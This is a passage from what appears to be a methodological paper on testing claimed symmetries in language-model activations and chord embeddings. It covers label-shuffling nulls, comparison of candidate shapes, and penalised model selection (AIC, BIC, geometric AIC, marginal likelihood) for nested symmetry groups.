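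Their results for the months show why a tolerance is necessary. Exact invariance would make the two eigenvalues of the once-a-year wave equal, but in the Wikipedia extract they are 2.17 and 1.59. Without a tolerance set beforehand, a reader cannot tell whether this gap is small enough to count as approximate symmetry. One way to set the tolerance is to measure how much the eigenvalues vary from sampling noise. Storan and colleagues did this by cutting the corpus into 40 segments and drawing from them at random, with replacement, to make 300 new corpora.

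An exception needs a reason that does not depend on the fit. A researcher who may drop up to three of the twelve months has 299 sets of months to choose from, and one of them will look better than the full year. The filter for "may" is more defensible because its rule does not refer to the circle. It keeps the word only if the next two tokens are digits, the previous token is a digit, or a neighbouring token is another month. It retains 3,129 of 19,115 occurrences, about as many as for the other months, and raises the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions from 0.90 to 0.96. A researcher could still have tried several rules and kept the best, however.

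The choice of score can change the conclusion. For the star activations in Mistral Large 2, the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions on the sphere is 0.92, but this measures only one three-dimensional block, which Storan and colleagues picked as the best match within the four leading directions. The proposed symmetry applies to the whole Gram matrix. When they average that matrix over pairs of objects with similar separations in the sky, the averages explain only 49% of its variance.

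### Which changes to the activations count

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose a similar record for any claim about a network's internal vectors. (The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as directions.) The record must state four things: the group of transformations that count as mere changes of description, the mathematical object the claim is about, the procedure that produces the object, and the property the object is said to have. When a researcher applies one of these transformations to the activations, the object must change accordingly, but whether it has the property must stay the same.

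Their group acts on descriptions of the activations, and a typical element rotates the coordinate axes. A different group acts on the months, which are concepts. A complete claim about the months needs both groups. The object could be the Gram matrix of the centred activations, and the predicate could be that calendar shifts leave it unchanged. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling of the activations preserve that predicate, since rescaling multiplies every entry by the same number. Stretching a single axis generally makes it false.

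A weaker predicate requires only that some matrix carry each month's vector to the next. Twelve linearly independent vectors always satisfy it. It might still seem stronger by the measure Yao and colleagues use, the largest group of changes under which a claim survives, because no invertible linear change affects whether it is true. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which Kornblith and colleagues identified in 2019. When a network has at least as many dimensions as there are sampled inputs, and the vectors are independent, no measure that is invariant to all invertible linear changes can distinguish one set of activations from another. With twelve months and thousands of dimensions, a test has to assume a particular inner product to be informative.

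The network's architecture limits that assumption, because its weights can compensate for a linear change to the activations inside an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. A head uses only the inner products of its query vectors with its key vectors. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse transpose of Λ therefore leaves the network's output the same, but it can turn a circle of months among the keys into a long ellipse. Many models also encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which allows fewer such changes but does not rule them out. These changes do not affect the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, so the record should name the exact point in the network as well as the layer.

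It should also list the processing steps in order. Yao and colleagues give the example of SVCCA, a method for comparing two networks. Its final step is invariant to all invertible linear changes, but the method as a whole is not, because an earlier step discards low-variance directions and a linear change can alter which directions those are. Reducing the months to a few principal components before testing for a representation likewise makes the result depend on which directions have low variance.

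### Shuffling the labels

A relabelling null is the distribution of a score when the labelling is random. The researcher keeps the vectors, shuffles the names, repeats the whole analysis and records the score. After many shuffles, the researcher calculates the p-value by counting the shuffles that scored at least as well as the true labelling, adding one, and dividing by the total number of shuffles plus one. If the analysis includes a search, the researcher must repeat it for each shuffle. Storan and colleagues did this for the stars, choosing the best three-dimensional block from the four leading directions for each shuffle. The shuffles scored 0.12 on average, and the true positions scored 0.92.

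For the months, they compared the first four principal components with the predicted circles. The mean cosine was 0.96 with the true labels. Over 500 shuffles of the labels, the mean was 0.35, and 5% of the shuffles exceeded 0.53. Shuffled labels score well above zero because the analysis rotates or reflects each predicted circle to match the data as closely as possible, which raises the cosine even for a random arrangement.

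For the chords, they tested the co-occurrence table directly. A group sorts the pairs of chords into classes whose entries should be equal. Replacing each entry by the average of its class gives the closest invariant table, and the score is

R² = Σ n(c) [A(c) − A]² / Σ [M(x, y) − A]²,

where n(c) is the number of entries in class c, A(c) is their average and A is the average of the whole table. The first sum is over classes and the second over entries. Transpositions and inversions of the 24 major and minor triads leave 19 free entries out of 300, and in the 371 Bach chorales that the authors analysed, the 19 averages explain 82.2% of the variance. None of 2,000 random relabellings came close, which gives a p-value of 1/2,001, or 0.0005. With unrelated random numbers in the table, R² would be about 0.06.

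These results show that the fit depends on which names are assigned to which group elements, but they do not rule out a smooth ordering without a symmetry. Consider a chain of twelve vectors in which each step has length one and is perpendicular to all earlier steps. The two ends are farther apart than any other pair, so the chain has no cyclic symmetry. After centring, its two leading components trace a horseshoe. If we label the chain in order and align it with the circle predicted for the months, the mean cosine is 0.93. Shuffled chains score in about the same range as shuffled months, so the chain would pass the test easily.

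R² distinguishes the two cases better. In the chain, the squared distance between two vectors is the number of steps between them, and cyclic averages explain 30% of the variance in these distances. With random labels, they explain 7% on average, so the chain may well score higher than its shuffles here too. But 30% is far below the 87% that Storan and colleagues report for cyclic averages of the months' co-occurrence table. Researchers should report the invariance score itself along with its p-value, because a meaningful order can be enough to produce a low p-value, even if it isn't cyclic.

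### Choosing from a fixed list of shapes

Researchers often have several plausible shapes in mind. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, present a method for comparing them. Each concept has a numerical label, such as the position of a date in the year, and each candidate shape is a formula for the distance between two labels. The method has three steps:

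1. Compute all the distances between labels and construct points with those distances, here in three dimensions. This is classical multidimensional scaling.
2. Fit a linear map from the activations to these points, with a small penalty on large weights.
3. Apply the map to held-out activations and compute the stress, which is the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of squared ideal distances.

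The held-out step is essential because a linear map can send independent vectors to any targets. A map that sent every activation to the same point would have a stress of 1.

Each prompt was a short text about three people and three dates, times or durations, ending with an incomplete sentence such as "The first person that took a bus was". The study compared seven distance formulas across all layers of several small language models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about three billion parameters. The score is minus the logarithm of the stress, so higher is better. δ is the difference between two labels.

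| Shape | Distance | Dates | Times of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2.27 | 1.21 |
| Discrete circle | Steps by the shorter way round | 2.21 | 1.14 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2.15 | 0.96 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | As above, with logarithms of the labels | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| Line | δ | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic line | Difference of the logarithms | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

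Some of these shapes correspond to symmetries. Every shift of the calendar preserves distances on the circle, partial shifts preserve distances on the line and the semicircle, and any permutation of the labels preserves distances between clusters. For dates, the circle fits best, but the semicircle fits nearly as well, even though it puts 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends. The evidence that the year forms a closed loop rather than an open curve is the gap between scores of 2.27 and 2.15.

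Tiblias and colleagues point out that scores often lie this close together. They therefore split the data into ten parts, fitted on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated the whole procedure five times. They used a Friedman test, which ranks the candidates within each split, to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would allow. They then compared the candidates in pairs with a Nemenyi test. For most tasks, these tests did not distinguish the top-ranked shape from those ranked second to fourth. They then drew 500 random resamples of the data, which produced a clear winner for every task but one.

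All 500 resamples come from the same prompts, so adding more resamples makes differences between the candidates look more significant without adding any evidence about new prompts or concepts. The tests also compare the candidates only with each other, so a shape that does best on every split can still be a poor description.

For times of day, for example, the paper found no organised shape at the end of the prompt, although a clear circle was present earlier, at the token that states the time. It suggests that the two times in each prompt may interfere with each other. The circle still comes first in the table, so the ranking alone would have hidden the failure, but its score is 1.21, far below its 2.27 for dates.

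The opposite failure occurred when the prompts asked who had done something in a warm or a cold month. Activations for the two answers separated cleanly, and six of the seven shapes received identical scores, as high as 6.31 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The exception was the circle, whose formula puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point. With two labels there is only one distance to match, so nearly any shape fits perfectly, which is Newman's objection on a small scale.

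A fixed list therefore needs an absolute standard too. One reference point is the score with random labels. For durations, Tiblias and colleagues found that random labels scored about 0.5 on the linear shape, while the true labels scored between 2.2 and 2.6. Another is the best score that the noise permits, which a researcher can estimate by predicting one half of the prompts for each concept from the other half. The researcher can then record in advance how far above the random-label score, and how close to this ceiling, a winner must be. If no candidate meets both requirements, the researcher should conclude that the list does not contain the right shape.

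### Searching within a known group

A candidate list can also consist of all the subgroups of one large group. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, prove that searching such a list can succeed. They study regression, in which a learner estimates an unknown function from noisy examples of its inputs and outputs. A known finite group G transforms the inputs. The transformations in some subgroup H leave the function's output unchanged, but the learner does not know H.

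The algorithm draws elements of G at random. For each element g, it fits the function twice, once freely and once under the constraint that moving the input by g leaves the output unchanged. It keeps g if the constrained fit's error on held-out data exceeds the free fit's error by no more than a threshold η. The constraint is true if g belongs to H, so it adds no error; otherwise it adds an error that can be detected with enough data. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure, products of the kept elements give exactly H. The algorithm never has to list the subgroups, and its running time grows as a polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension and the logarithm of the size of G, among other quantities.

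The guarantee has four main conditions:

- G is finite and known in advance.
- H makes up at least a fraction κ of G. The number of random draws grows in proportion to 1/κ.
- The function is exactly invariant under H.
- The function is a random draw that favours no direction in the space of H-invariant functions. This makes it unlikely that the function is almost invariant under some further element of G, which no realistic amount of data could detect.

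Because of the condition on κ, the search is practical only if the researcher chooses a small reference group G in advance. Suppose the true symmetry group H of the chords consisted of the twelve transpositions, and G of the 24 transpositions and inversions. Half of all random draws from G would then fall in H. But if a researcher who knew nothing about the calendar took G to be all 479,001,600 permutations of the months, only one draw in 39,916,800 would be a calendar shift, and the search would be hopeless in practice.

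The theorem's other conditions limit its use here. It requires exact invariance, which excludes the relaxed symmetries that cause the difficulty. The threshold η has to be smaller than the error that a false constraint introduces, and Soleymani and colleagues derive a lower bound on that error only by assuming the random draw. Their learner can also collect as many examples as it needs, whereas the twelve months give only one Gram matrix with 78 entries. The test is easier to apply here than the guarantee. For each move in a small reference group, a researcher can check whether assuming invariance under it makes predictions of new data worse.

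### Exploring first and confirming elsewhere

The candidate structure only has to be fixed before looking at the data used for the test. Researchers came across many of these shapes by looking at plots, and a rule against looking at any data first would have prevented those discoveries. A researcher can try any number of groups, layers and exceptions on one model or corpus, write down the combination that worked best, and then apply it unchanged to another. If the researcher revises the structure after seeing the second dataset, the revised version has to be tested on a third.

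The musical example comes close to this. In 2021, Lahnala and colleagues found the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords and keys, in chord embeddings trained on about 89,000 popular songs. Music theorists had already described transpositions and inversions as a group acting on chords. Storan and colleagues could therefore take the group and the labelling from earlier work and test them on Bach's music, which is very different from popular songs. The leading plane of the Bach embeddings was the circle of fifths, with a mean cosine of 0.98 between prediction and data. However, Storan and colleagues did not fix everything beforehand. They left the group's one-dimensional representations out of the prediction because they already knew that these hardly appear in the Bach embeddings, and they later compared seven other structures.

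The stars are a weaker case. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found the sphere in seven language models in 2026. Storan and colleagues then predicted from the symmetry that further directions should contain spherical harmonics of higher degree, and they found these in the expected order in five of the seven models. However, they tested this new prediction on the same activations in which the sphere was first found. They then used a separate source, old astronomy books, but they chose the books partly by how closely word co-occurrence followed positions in the sky.

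A confirmation adds more when the second dataset is more independent of the first. Tiblias and colleagues found the same winning shapes for most tasks in models from three companies, so the shapes are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But large language models probably share much of their training text, and a peculiarity of that text would appear in all of them. A claim about the statistics of language is therefore better tested on a new corpus than on a new model. For claims about the network itself, Yao and colleagues recommend checking that the geometry recurs when training starts from other random seeds before generalising from one trained network.

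## Penalties for choosing between nested symmetries

A researcher who fixes a list of candidate groups in advance still has to choose among them. The months' co-occurrence table might stay the same when all months move by one place, or only when they move by three, or only when they move by six. These symmetries leave 7, 21 and 42 of the table's 78 distinct entries free, respectively. Every table with the one-place symmetry also has the other two, because repeating a one-place move produces the three-place and six-place moves. The closest table with three-place symmetry is therefore always at least as close to the data as the closest table with one-place symmetry, even if the one-place symmetry is exact and the data differ from it only by noise.

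### The inclusion problem

Kenichi Kanatani, a computer vision researcher, raised this problem in 1997 in a comment on work by Zabrodsky, Peleg and Avnir, who had measured a figure's symmetry by its distance from the nearest symmetric figure. A less symmetric class contains the more symmetric one, so it always fits at least as well, and distance alone can never be used to choose between them. Dempsey and Moeck (2020), in *Objective, Probabilistic, and Generalized Noise Level Dependent Classifications*, observe that two decades later both computer vision researchers and crystallographers had mostly overlooked the comment.

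Triono, Ohta and Kanatani (1998), in *Automatic Recognition of Regular Figures by Geometric AIC*, illustrate the problem with a drawing program that tidies up shapes sketched with a mouse. Every square is a rectangle, so the nearest rectangle to a rough sketch is always at least as close as the nearest square. A program that picks the nearest class would almost never draw a square. The programmer could add a rule that a rectangle counts as a square if its sides differ by less than some percentage, but the percentage would be arbitrary. A tolerance for approximate symmetry has the same weakness.

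A penalty on the number of free parameters can replace the tolerance if the candidate groups impose different equations, but some groups impose the same ones. For example, shifts of the calendar form a group of 12 elements, and adding reversal gives a group of 24. Because a co-occurrence table is symmetric, invariance under either group leaves the same seven entries free. The two groups allow exactly the same tables, so no penalty can separate them.

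### Three criteria and a threshold

The two best-known criteria are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

Here N is the number of data points, k is the number of free parameters, and L is the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the data when its parameters have their best-fitting values. The researcher computes the score for each candidate and chooses the lowest. (Kanatani (2010), in *Geometric BIC*, writes BIC at half this size, which does not affect the choice.)

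AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same source. By fitting noise, an unnecessary parameter raises 2 ln L by about 1 on average on the fitted data and lowers it by about 1 on new data, so AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter. BIC approximates the probability that a model is true, if all candidates were equally probable beforehand. When the simpler of two nested models is true and they differ by one parameter, AIC selects the larger one about 16% of the time, however much data there is. BIC makes this error about 2% of the time with 300 data points, and the rate falls towards zero as the number of points grows.

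Both derivations assume many independent observations, whereas a researcher often has a single image or a single table. Kanatani therefore derived a geometric AIC for the case in which the noise is small:

Geometric AIC = J + 2(dN + p)ε²

J is the residual, the sum of squared distances between the data and the fitted model. N is again the number of data points, ε² is the noise variance, p is the number of model parameters, and d is the dimension of the shape on which the model places each data point. For example, a line has d = 1 because a point can lie anywhere along it. In an invariant table, each entry must equal the value of its class, so d = 0 and the criterion is J + 2pε², where p is the number of free entries.

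Suppose a table has n distinct entries. A group H leaves p(H) of them free, and a larger group G, which contains H, leaves only p(G). The more symmetric model wins if

J(G) + 2p(G)ε² < J(H) + 2p(H)ε².

The noise is usually unknown, but if the table really is invariant under H, then J(H)/(n − p(H)) estimates ε² without bias, whether or not the larger symmetry also holds. Substituting this and dividing by J(H) gives the threshold

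J(G)/J(H) < 1 + 2[p(H) − p(G)]/[n − p(H)].

A quadrilateral has eight coordinates. Rectangles satisfy three equations, which leaves five coordinates free, and squares satisfy four, which leaves four free, so the threshold is 1 + 2/3. The drawing program of Triono and colleagues therefore draws a square if the square's residual is at most 5/3 of the rectangle's.

For the months, the threshold for choosing between three-place and one-place moves is 1 + 28/57, or 1.49. The one-place averages explain 87% of the variance, leaving 13% unexplained. The three-place averages would have to leave less than 13/1.49, or 8.7%, unexplained, and so explain more than 91.3%. Noise alone would raise their share to about 90%.

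The threshold can also accept a false symmetry. Let Δ be the squared distance between the true, noise-free table and the closest table that is invariant under G. On average J(G) exceeds J(H) by Δ + [p(H) − p(G)]ε², and the criterion allows an excess of 2[p(H) − p(G)]ε². It therefore tends to select G whenever Δ is less than [p(H) − p(G)]ε². This is sensible for prediction, because averaging more entries together removes more error than the false equations add. But selecting G doesn't show that the symmetry is exact, and the same criterion would reject G if the noise were low enough.

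### True symmetries and pseudosymmetries in crystals

Crystallographers routinely have to make this distinction. A pattern that repeats in two directions has one of 17 plane symmetry groups. It may also have a pseudosymmetry, a further symmetry that almost holds. If a researcher treats the pseudosymmetry as real and averages the image over it, the average mixes parts that differ. CRISP, a widely used program, computes several measures of deviation from symmetry and leaves the decision to the user, with the advice to choose the higher symmetry when in doubt.

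Moeck (2022), in *Objective crystallographic symmetry classifications of a noisy crystal pattern*, tested the geometric AIC on a pattern whose true symmetry group is known to be p4, which contains quarter-turns. The pattern came from a painted ceramic work by the artist Eva Knoll, which Moeck extended digitally to about 144 repeats. It appears to have the larger group p4gm, which also contains reflections, and Moeck himself made this mistake at first. A mirror line would require certain distances at the tips of a bow-tie motif to be equal, but they differ by about 20%. Moeck made three versions of the pattern, with no added noise, a modest amount and a larger amount, and analysed a circular area of about 88 repeats in each.

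The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of the image and keep the N coefficients that belong to the repeating pattern.
2. For each candidate group, average the coefficients that the symmetry relates. J is the sum of squared differences between the original and averaged coefficients.
3. Among the groups with two or three operations (not counting translations), take the one with the smallest J as the starting point.
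4. Move up to a larger group only if it passes the threshold against every smaller group it contains at the level below, and those groups have passed in turn.

A group with m operations leaves about N/m coefficients free, so the threshold becomes

J(G)/J(H) < 1 + 2[m(G) − m(H)]/(m(G)[m(H) − 1]).

The residual may double when moving from half-turns (m = 2) to quarter-turns (m = 4), but it may rise by only a third when moving from p4 (m = 4) to p4gm (m = 8).

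The fourth step is needed because the noise estimate comes from the smaller group. If that group is only a pseudosymmetry, its residual includes a systematic error, so the estimated noise is too high and the larger group is accepted too easily. On the version without added noise, the method correctly classified half-turns and quarter-turns as genuine symmetries and the reflections as pseudosymmetries.

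The method partly broke down on the noisiest pattern. Moeck also classifies the symmetry of the Fourier coefficients' amplitudes, ignoring their phases, which must be compatible with the plane symmetry group. For that pattern, the best-scoring answers from the two classifications contradicted each other. He attributes such contradictions to noise that is too strong for the small-noise formula or too far from Gaussian. Because both classifications use the same image, the researcher can at least tell from the contradiction that something is wrong.

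Dempsey and Moeck had earlier tested 14 versions of another pattern, with four image areas each. Purely Gaussian noise caused no errors, even at the highest setting of their image editor. When they made the noise mixture less Gaussian, one of the 56 classifications failed, on the noisiest image and the smallest area. Both studies used synthetic patterns with thousands of pixels per repeat, which is far more data than a criterion would have in a table for 12 months or 24 chords.

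### Seven symmetries for Bach's chords

Several nested symmetries could apply to the 24 major and minor triads. A transposition moves every chord up by the same interval. An inversion turns the scale upside down, which exchanges major and minor chords. Invariance under transpositions alone leaves 26 of the 300 distinct co-occurrence entries free: seven for pairs of major chords, seven for pairs of minor chords and twelve for mixed pairs. Adding inversions leaves 19 free. The seven extra equations require two major chords to have the same entry as two minor chords the same distance apart, for each distance from zero to six semitones. Inversions add no constraints on the mixed pairs.

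Storan and colleagues compared these two hypotheses with five others. They report the number of free entries for each and R², the share of variance explained, but do not calculate AIC or BIC. Both can be worked out from the published figures if the 300 entries are treated as independent measurements with equal Gaussian noise. With the noise variance estimated from each fit, −2 ln L equals 300 ln(1 − R²) plus a constant, so, leaving out the constant,

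AIC = 300 ln(1 − R²) + 2k and BIC = 300 ln(1 − R²) + 5.70k,

where 5.70 is ln 300.

| Hypothesis | Free entries | R² | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 | −479.8 | −409.4 |
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 | −479.6 | −383.3 |
| One circle of 24, major and minor alternating | 13 | 0.699 | −334.2 | −286.0 |
| One circle of 12, each major chord on its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 | −285.9 | −260.0 |
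| Transposition and inversion, conjugate elements merged | 9 | 0.435 | −153.3 | −119.9 |
| Separate major and minor circles, mixed entries constant | 15 | 0.440 | −143.9 | −88.4 |
| PLR group | 19 | 0.442 | −137.0 | −66.6 |

(Two group elements g and h are conjugate if h = aga⁻¹ for some element a. The PLR group, another standard group in music theory, moves minor chords down whenever it moves major chords up.)

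The comparison between the PLR group and the group of transpositions and inversions doesn't depend on a penalty, because both groups have 24 elements and leave 19 entries free. The PLR group's averages explain 44% of the variance, compared with 82% for transposition and inversion.

AIC and BIC disagree about the top two hypotheses. The AIC scores are nearly tied, with a difference of 0.2, but BIC favours transposition and inversion by 26.1 points, or 18.9 bits (one bit is 2 ln 2 points on this scale). Moeck (2018), in *Towards generalized noise-level dependent crystallographic symmetry classifications*, recommends converting AIC scores into weights that add up to one, so that a near tie isn't reported as a definite classification. For the top two hypotheses alone, the weights are 53% and 47%. The same conversion of the BIC scores gives odds of about 470,000 to 1 in favour of transposition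 and inversion.

The geometric AIC with its own noise estimate also gives nearly a tie. Adding inversions increases the residual by a factor of 0.178/0.170, or 1.047, just under the threshold of 1 + 14/274, or 1.051. Equivalently, each of the seven extra numbers in the transposition-only model explains 1.8 times as much variance as noise would be expected to contribute, and the criterion requires at least twice as much.

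### Why the chord scores are fragile

The published R² values are rounded to three decimals. This matters less than the other assumptions, but it could by itself shift the AIC difference to 1.9 points in favour of inversions or 1.5 points against them. The BIC lead would stay between 24 and 28 points.

**The entries depend on each other.** All 300 come from the same 24,374 chords in 371 chorales, so an unusual passage changes many of them at once. Each chord's frequency also affects all 24 entries in its row. Entries for rare chords are noisier than those for common ones, and every entry must lie between −2 and 2, so equal Gaussian noise is only a rough approximation. Dependence usually reduces the effective number of data points below 300. The AIC result depends on the exact number, because AIC favors including inversions below 304 data points and excluding them above that.

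R² sums over all 576 cells of the table, so it counts each of the 276 pairs of different chords twice and each of the 24 diagonal entries once. Using N = 576 would be wrong, because the second copy of a pair adds no information, but it shows how sensitive the scores are to N. AIC would then favour the transposition-only model by 12.5 points, and BIC would favour the model with inversions by 18.

**The residual may not be noise.** The unconstrained table, with all 300 entries free, has zero residual. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so both criteria automatically select this table. Moeck's procedure has the same problem at the bottom of the hierarchy, where a model with no symmetry beyond repetition has zero residual. He assumes that the pattern has some further symmetry. For chords, this would assume part of what the researcher wants to test.

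A separate estimate of the noise avoids that assumption. If σ² is the known noise variance of an entry, −2 ln L becomes J/σ² plus a constant, and the same criterion can compare the unconstrained table with the constrained ones. The choice then depends on how much of the variance in the table is noise.

| Noise as a share of variance | Lowest AIC | Lowest BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | No symmetry | No symmetry |
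| 3% to 6% | No symmetry | Transposition only |
| 6% to 9% | No symmetry | Transposition and inversion |
| 9% to 17% | Transposition only | Transposition and inversion |
| Above 17% | Transposition and inversion | Transposition and inversion |

The earlier scores treat the whole residual as noise, which puts the chords at about 17% or slightly higher. A researcher could measure how much of the residual is actually noise by resampling the chorales, as Storan and colleagues resampled Wikipedia for the months. Their test on held-out chorales is another way to compare the hypotheses without assuming a noise level.

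The table also shows a general problem with approximate symmetries. If Bach treated major and minor chords slightly differently, more music would reduce the noise but not that difference. With enough data, both criteria would reject inversions and eventually transpositions too. A penalised comparison of exact symmetries can establish that the data are too noisy to reveal a departure from symmetry, but establishing that the departure is small requires a model that allows small departures.

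### The marginal likelihood as an automatic penalty

Bayesian statistics provides such a model. The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability that a model gives the data after averaging over its parameters θ:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The prior p(θ) specifies which parameter values are plausible before the data arrive. A flexible model can fit many different tables, but its total probability is one, so it assigns less to each. If a simpler model also fits the data, the flexible model has assigned most of its probability to tables that did not occur, which penalizes its flexibility without a separate penalty term.

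BIC approximates this integral. With many data points, the likelihood concentrates around the best-fitting parameters, in a region whose width shrinks as 1/√N in each direction. Integrating over that region multiplies the best likelihood by a factor proportional to 1/√N for each parameter, so each parameter adds ln N to −2 ln p. Kanatani explains that Schwarz obtained BIC from such an expansion by dropping the terms that do not grow with N, including the prior. For geometric problems, Kanatani's expansion in the noise level replaces the 2ε² per parameter in the geometric AIC with −ε² ln ε². That penalty depends on the units of measurement, so the researcher must fix the units before comparing models.

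The approximation is poor for the chords. BIC charges ln 300 for each extra number, as if all 300 entries helped to determine it. In fact, each of the seven extra numbers is the difference between an average over major pairs and an average over minor pairs, and each average covers at most 12 entries. The marginal likelihood can be worked out directly for such a difference. Let D be the observed difference, s² its noise variance, and ω the standard deviation of the true difference under the prior. The evidence for a true difference of exactly zero, relative to the evidence for this prior, is

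√(1 + ω²/s²) · exp[−(D²/2s²) · ω²/(ω² + s²)].

The square root increases with ω because a wider prior puts more probability on differences much larger than the observed one. The exponential falls as D grows because a large observed difference is unlikely if the true difference is zero.

The next table gives the product of this ratio over the seven distances, again treating the entries as independent and the residual as noise. The calculation also assumes that the seven differences contribute equally to the lost fit, because the published R² gives only their total contribution. Prior widths are in units of the standard deviation of the entries in the whole table.

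| Expected size of major–minor differences (ω) | Evidence for exact inversion symmetry, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.25 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 18.9 |

The 18.9 bits from BIC correspond to a prior under which major and minor differ by about three times the spread of the entire table, which few musicians would expect. With a more moderate prior width of 1, the evidence still favors exact symmetry by 8 bits, or odds of about 300 to 1. With a width of 0.25 or less, the evidence is nearly even.

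A narrow prior is a relaxed symmetry, in which inversions hold approximately, with departures of a stated size. At ω = 0, inversion symmetry is exact, and at large ω the major and minor entries are unrelated. The chords fit an approximate inversion symmetry about as well as an exact one, and both fit much better than a model in which major and minor chords may differ freely. The researcher has to choose ω beforehand or average over a range of values. The value with the highest evidence, about 0.16, improves on exact symmetry by only about 1 bit, and choosing it after seeing the data would offset some of that gain. The marginal likelihood also includes no penalty for choosing structures suggested by the data. Storan and colleagues, for example, chose two of their alternatives partly from a plot of the chord embeddings. The freedom to choose labels needs a separate penalty.

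Machine learning researchers have used the marginal likelihood to learn symmetries during training. Training error can't be used for this because requiring a function to be invariant never improves its fit to the training data, which is the inclusion problem. In 2018, van der Wilk and colleagues used the marginal likelihood to learn which transformations of an image should leave a model's prediction unchanged. *Noether's Razor* (2024) used it to learn the symmetries of simulated mechanical systems, where each continuous symmetry corresponds to a conserved quantity such as momentum. Both maximised a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, since the exact integral is intractable for their models. If the bound is looser for one symmetry than for another, the ranking can be wrong.

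### A Bayesian method that favours smaller groups

Some Bayesian methods for finding symmetries lack this penalty. *A Bayesian Framework for Symmetry Inference in Chaotic Attractors* (Ghanem, Chang and Mrad, 2025) studies attractors, the sets of states towards which a dynamical system settles. An attractor in the plane may have the symmetry of a regular polygon with n sides, whose n rotations and n reflections form the dihedral group D(n). The data are a cloud of noisy points from one trajectory.

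For each candidate group, the method applies every element to the cloud and measures the Wasserstein distance between the original and the moved cloud. This is the root-mean-square distance between paired points in the two clouds, using the pairing that makes it smallest. The group's mismatch C is the average of the squared Wasserstein distances. All groups start with equal probability, and after the update each group's probability is proportional to exp(−λC), where the researcher chooses λ.

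In a test with 150 points from a system with the symmetry of a triangle, D(3), the data were too noisy for the pattern to be visible by eye. The method gave D(3) a probability of 72.8%. An earlier method, which accepts a group if all its distances are below a threshold, identified D(3) only for thresholds between about 0.349 and 0.391.

The new method still requires a choice of λ. The odds between two groups are exp(−λ) raised to the difference in their costs C, so doubling λ squares the odds. If one rival group had held all the remaining 27.2% of the probability, using λ = 500 instead of 250 would have raised the probability of D(3) to 88% on the same data. A marginal likelihood has no such setting once the researcher has specified the noise and the prior, but exp(−λC) is not the probability of the data under any stated model of how the points arose.

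The same paper applies the method to people walking with a knee brace, an ankle brace or no brace. The most probable group was D(2) without a brace (75.5%), D(3) with the knee brace (10.9%) and D(4) with the ankle brace (3.8%). Ghanem and colleagues interpret these differences as changes in the symmetry of walking, but with the ankle brace, groups other than D(4) share more than 96% of the probability. The researchers also selected five of the ten subjects because their data best distinguished the three conditions, so the differences need to be confirmed on new subjects.

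The paper describes its cost as a form of Occam's razor that favours the smallest group consistent with the data. This is the reverse of Kanatani's penalty. The smaller of two nested groups has the lower cost whenever its elements move the cloud less, on average, than the larger group's additional elements do. The group that contains only the identity always has a cost of zero, so it would have the lowest cost in every comparison if the list included it.

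In a second test, Ghanem and colleagues placed eight random points in one sector of the plane, copied them with the 24 elements of D(12), and added a little noise to the 192 points. The method divided its probability among D(12) and its subgroups D(2), D(3), D(4) and D(6). Ghanem and colleagues regard this split as an accurate expression of ambiguity, since the cloud has all five symmetries. But the groups differ greatly in how much they explain. A researcher who assumes D(12) has to specify only eight points, or 16 coordinates, and the group determines the rest. Assuming only D(2) requires specifying 48 points, or 96 coordinates, and treats the cloud's remaining symmetry as a coincidence. A penalty for free coordinates would clearly favor D(12) as long as its residual stayed within the noise.

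## Description length for labellings, partial domains and exceptions

AIC, BIC and the marginal likelihood penalize the parameters that a symmetry leaves free. As researchers usually apply them, they do not penalize choosing a labelling after seeing the data, leaving concepts out of a partial map, or treating "May" as an exception. A description length measures all of these choices in bits.

The minimum description length principle selects the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, and Peter Grünwald's 2007 textbook is a standard account. Its simplest form is the two-part code:

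L = L(model) + L(data given the model).

A sender states the model and then uses it to state the data, and a receiver must be able to recover the data from the two parts. Picking one of m equally likely options takes log₂ m bits, and stating an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A flexible model shortens the second part but lengthens the first.

Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, point out that cross-entropy, a common measure of fit, counts only the second part. It is the same for a program that stores a rule once and reuses it as for one that stores a separate copy for every case, if both compute the same probabilities. They also prove that a symmetry can shorten the first part. If one variable depends on another only through its orbit (the set of values that the group carries into one another), the sender needs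 one column of probabilities per orbit instead of one per value. The saving grows without limit as the values become more precise, provided the number of orbits stays fixed. They give reflections as an example, but a reflection only pairs values, so it would only halve the table.

### A price list for the months

A code for the months must specify the group, the labelling, the free entries of the co-occurrence table and the residuals. Storan and colleagues report that the averages for the seven gaps between months explain 87% of the table's variance. To calculate the code lengths below, we treat the table's 78 distinct entries as independent, with equal Gaussian noise.

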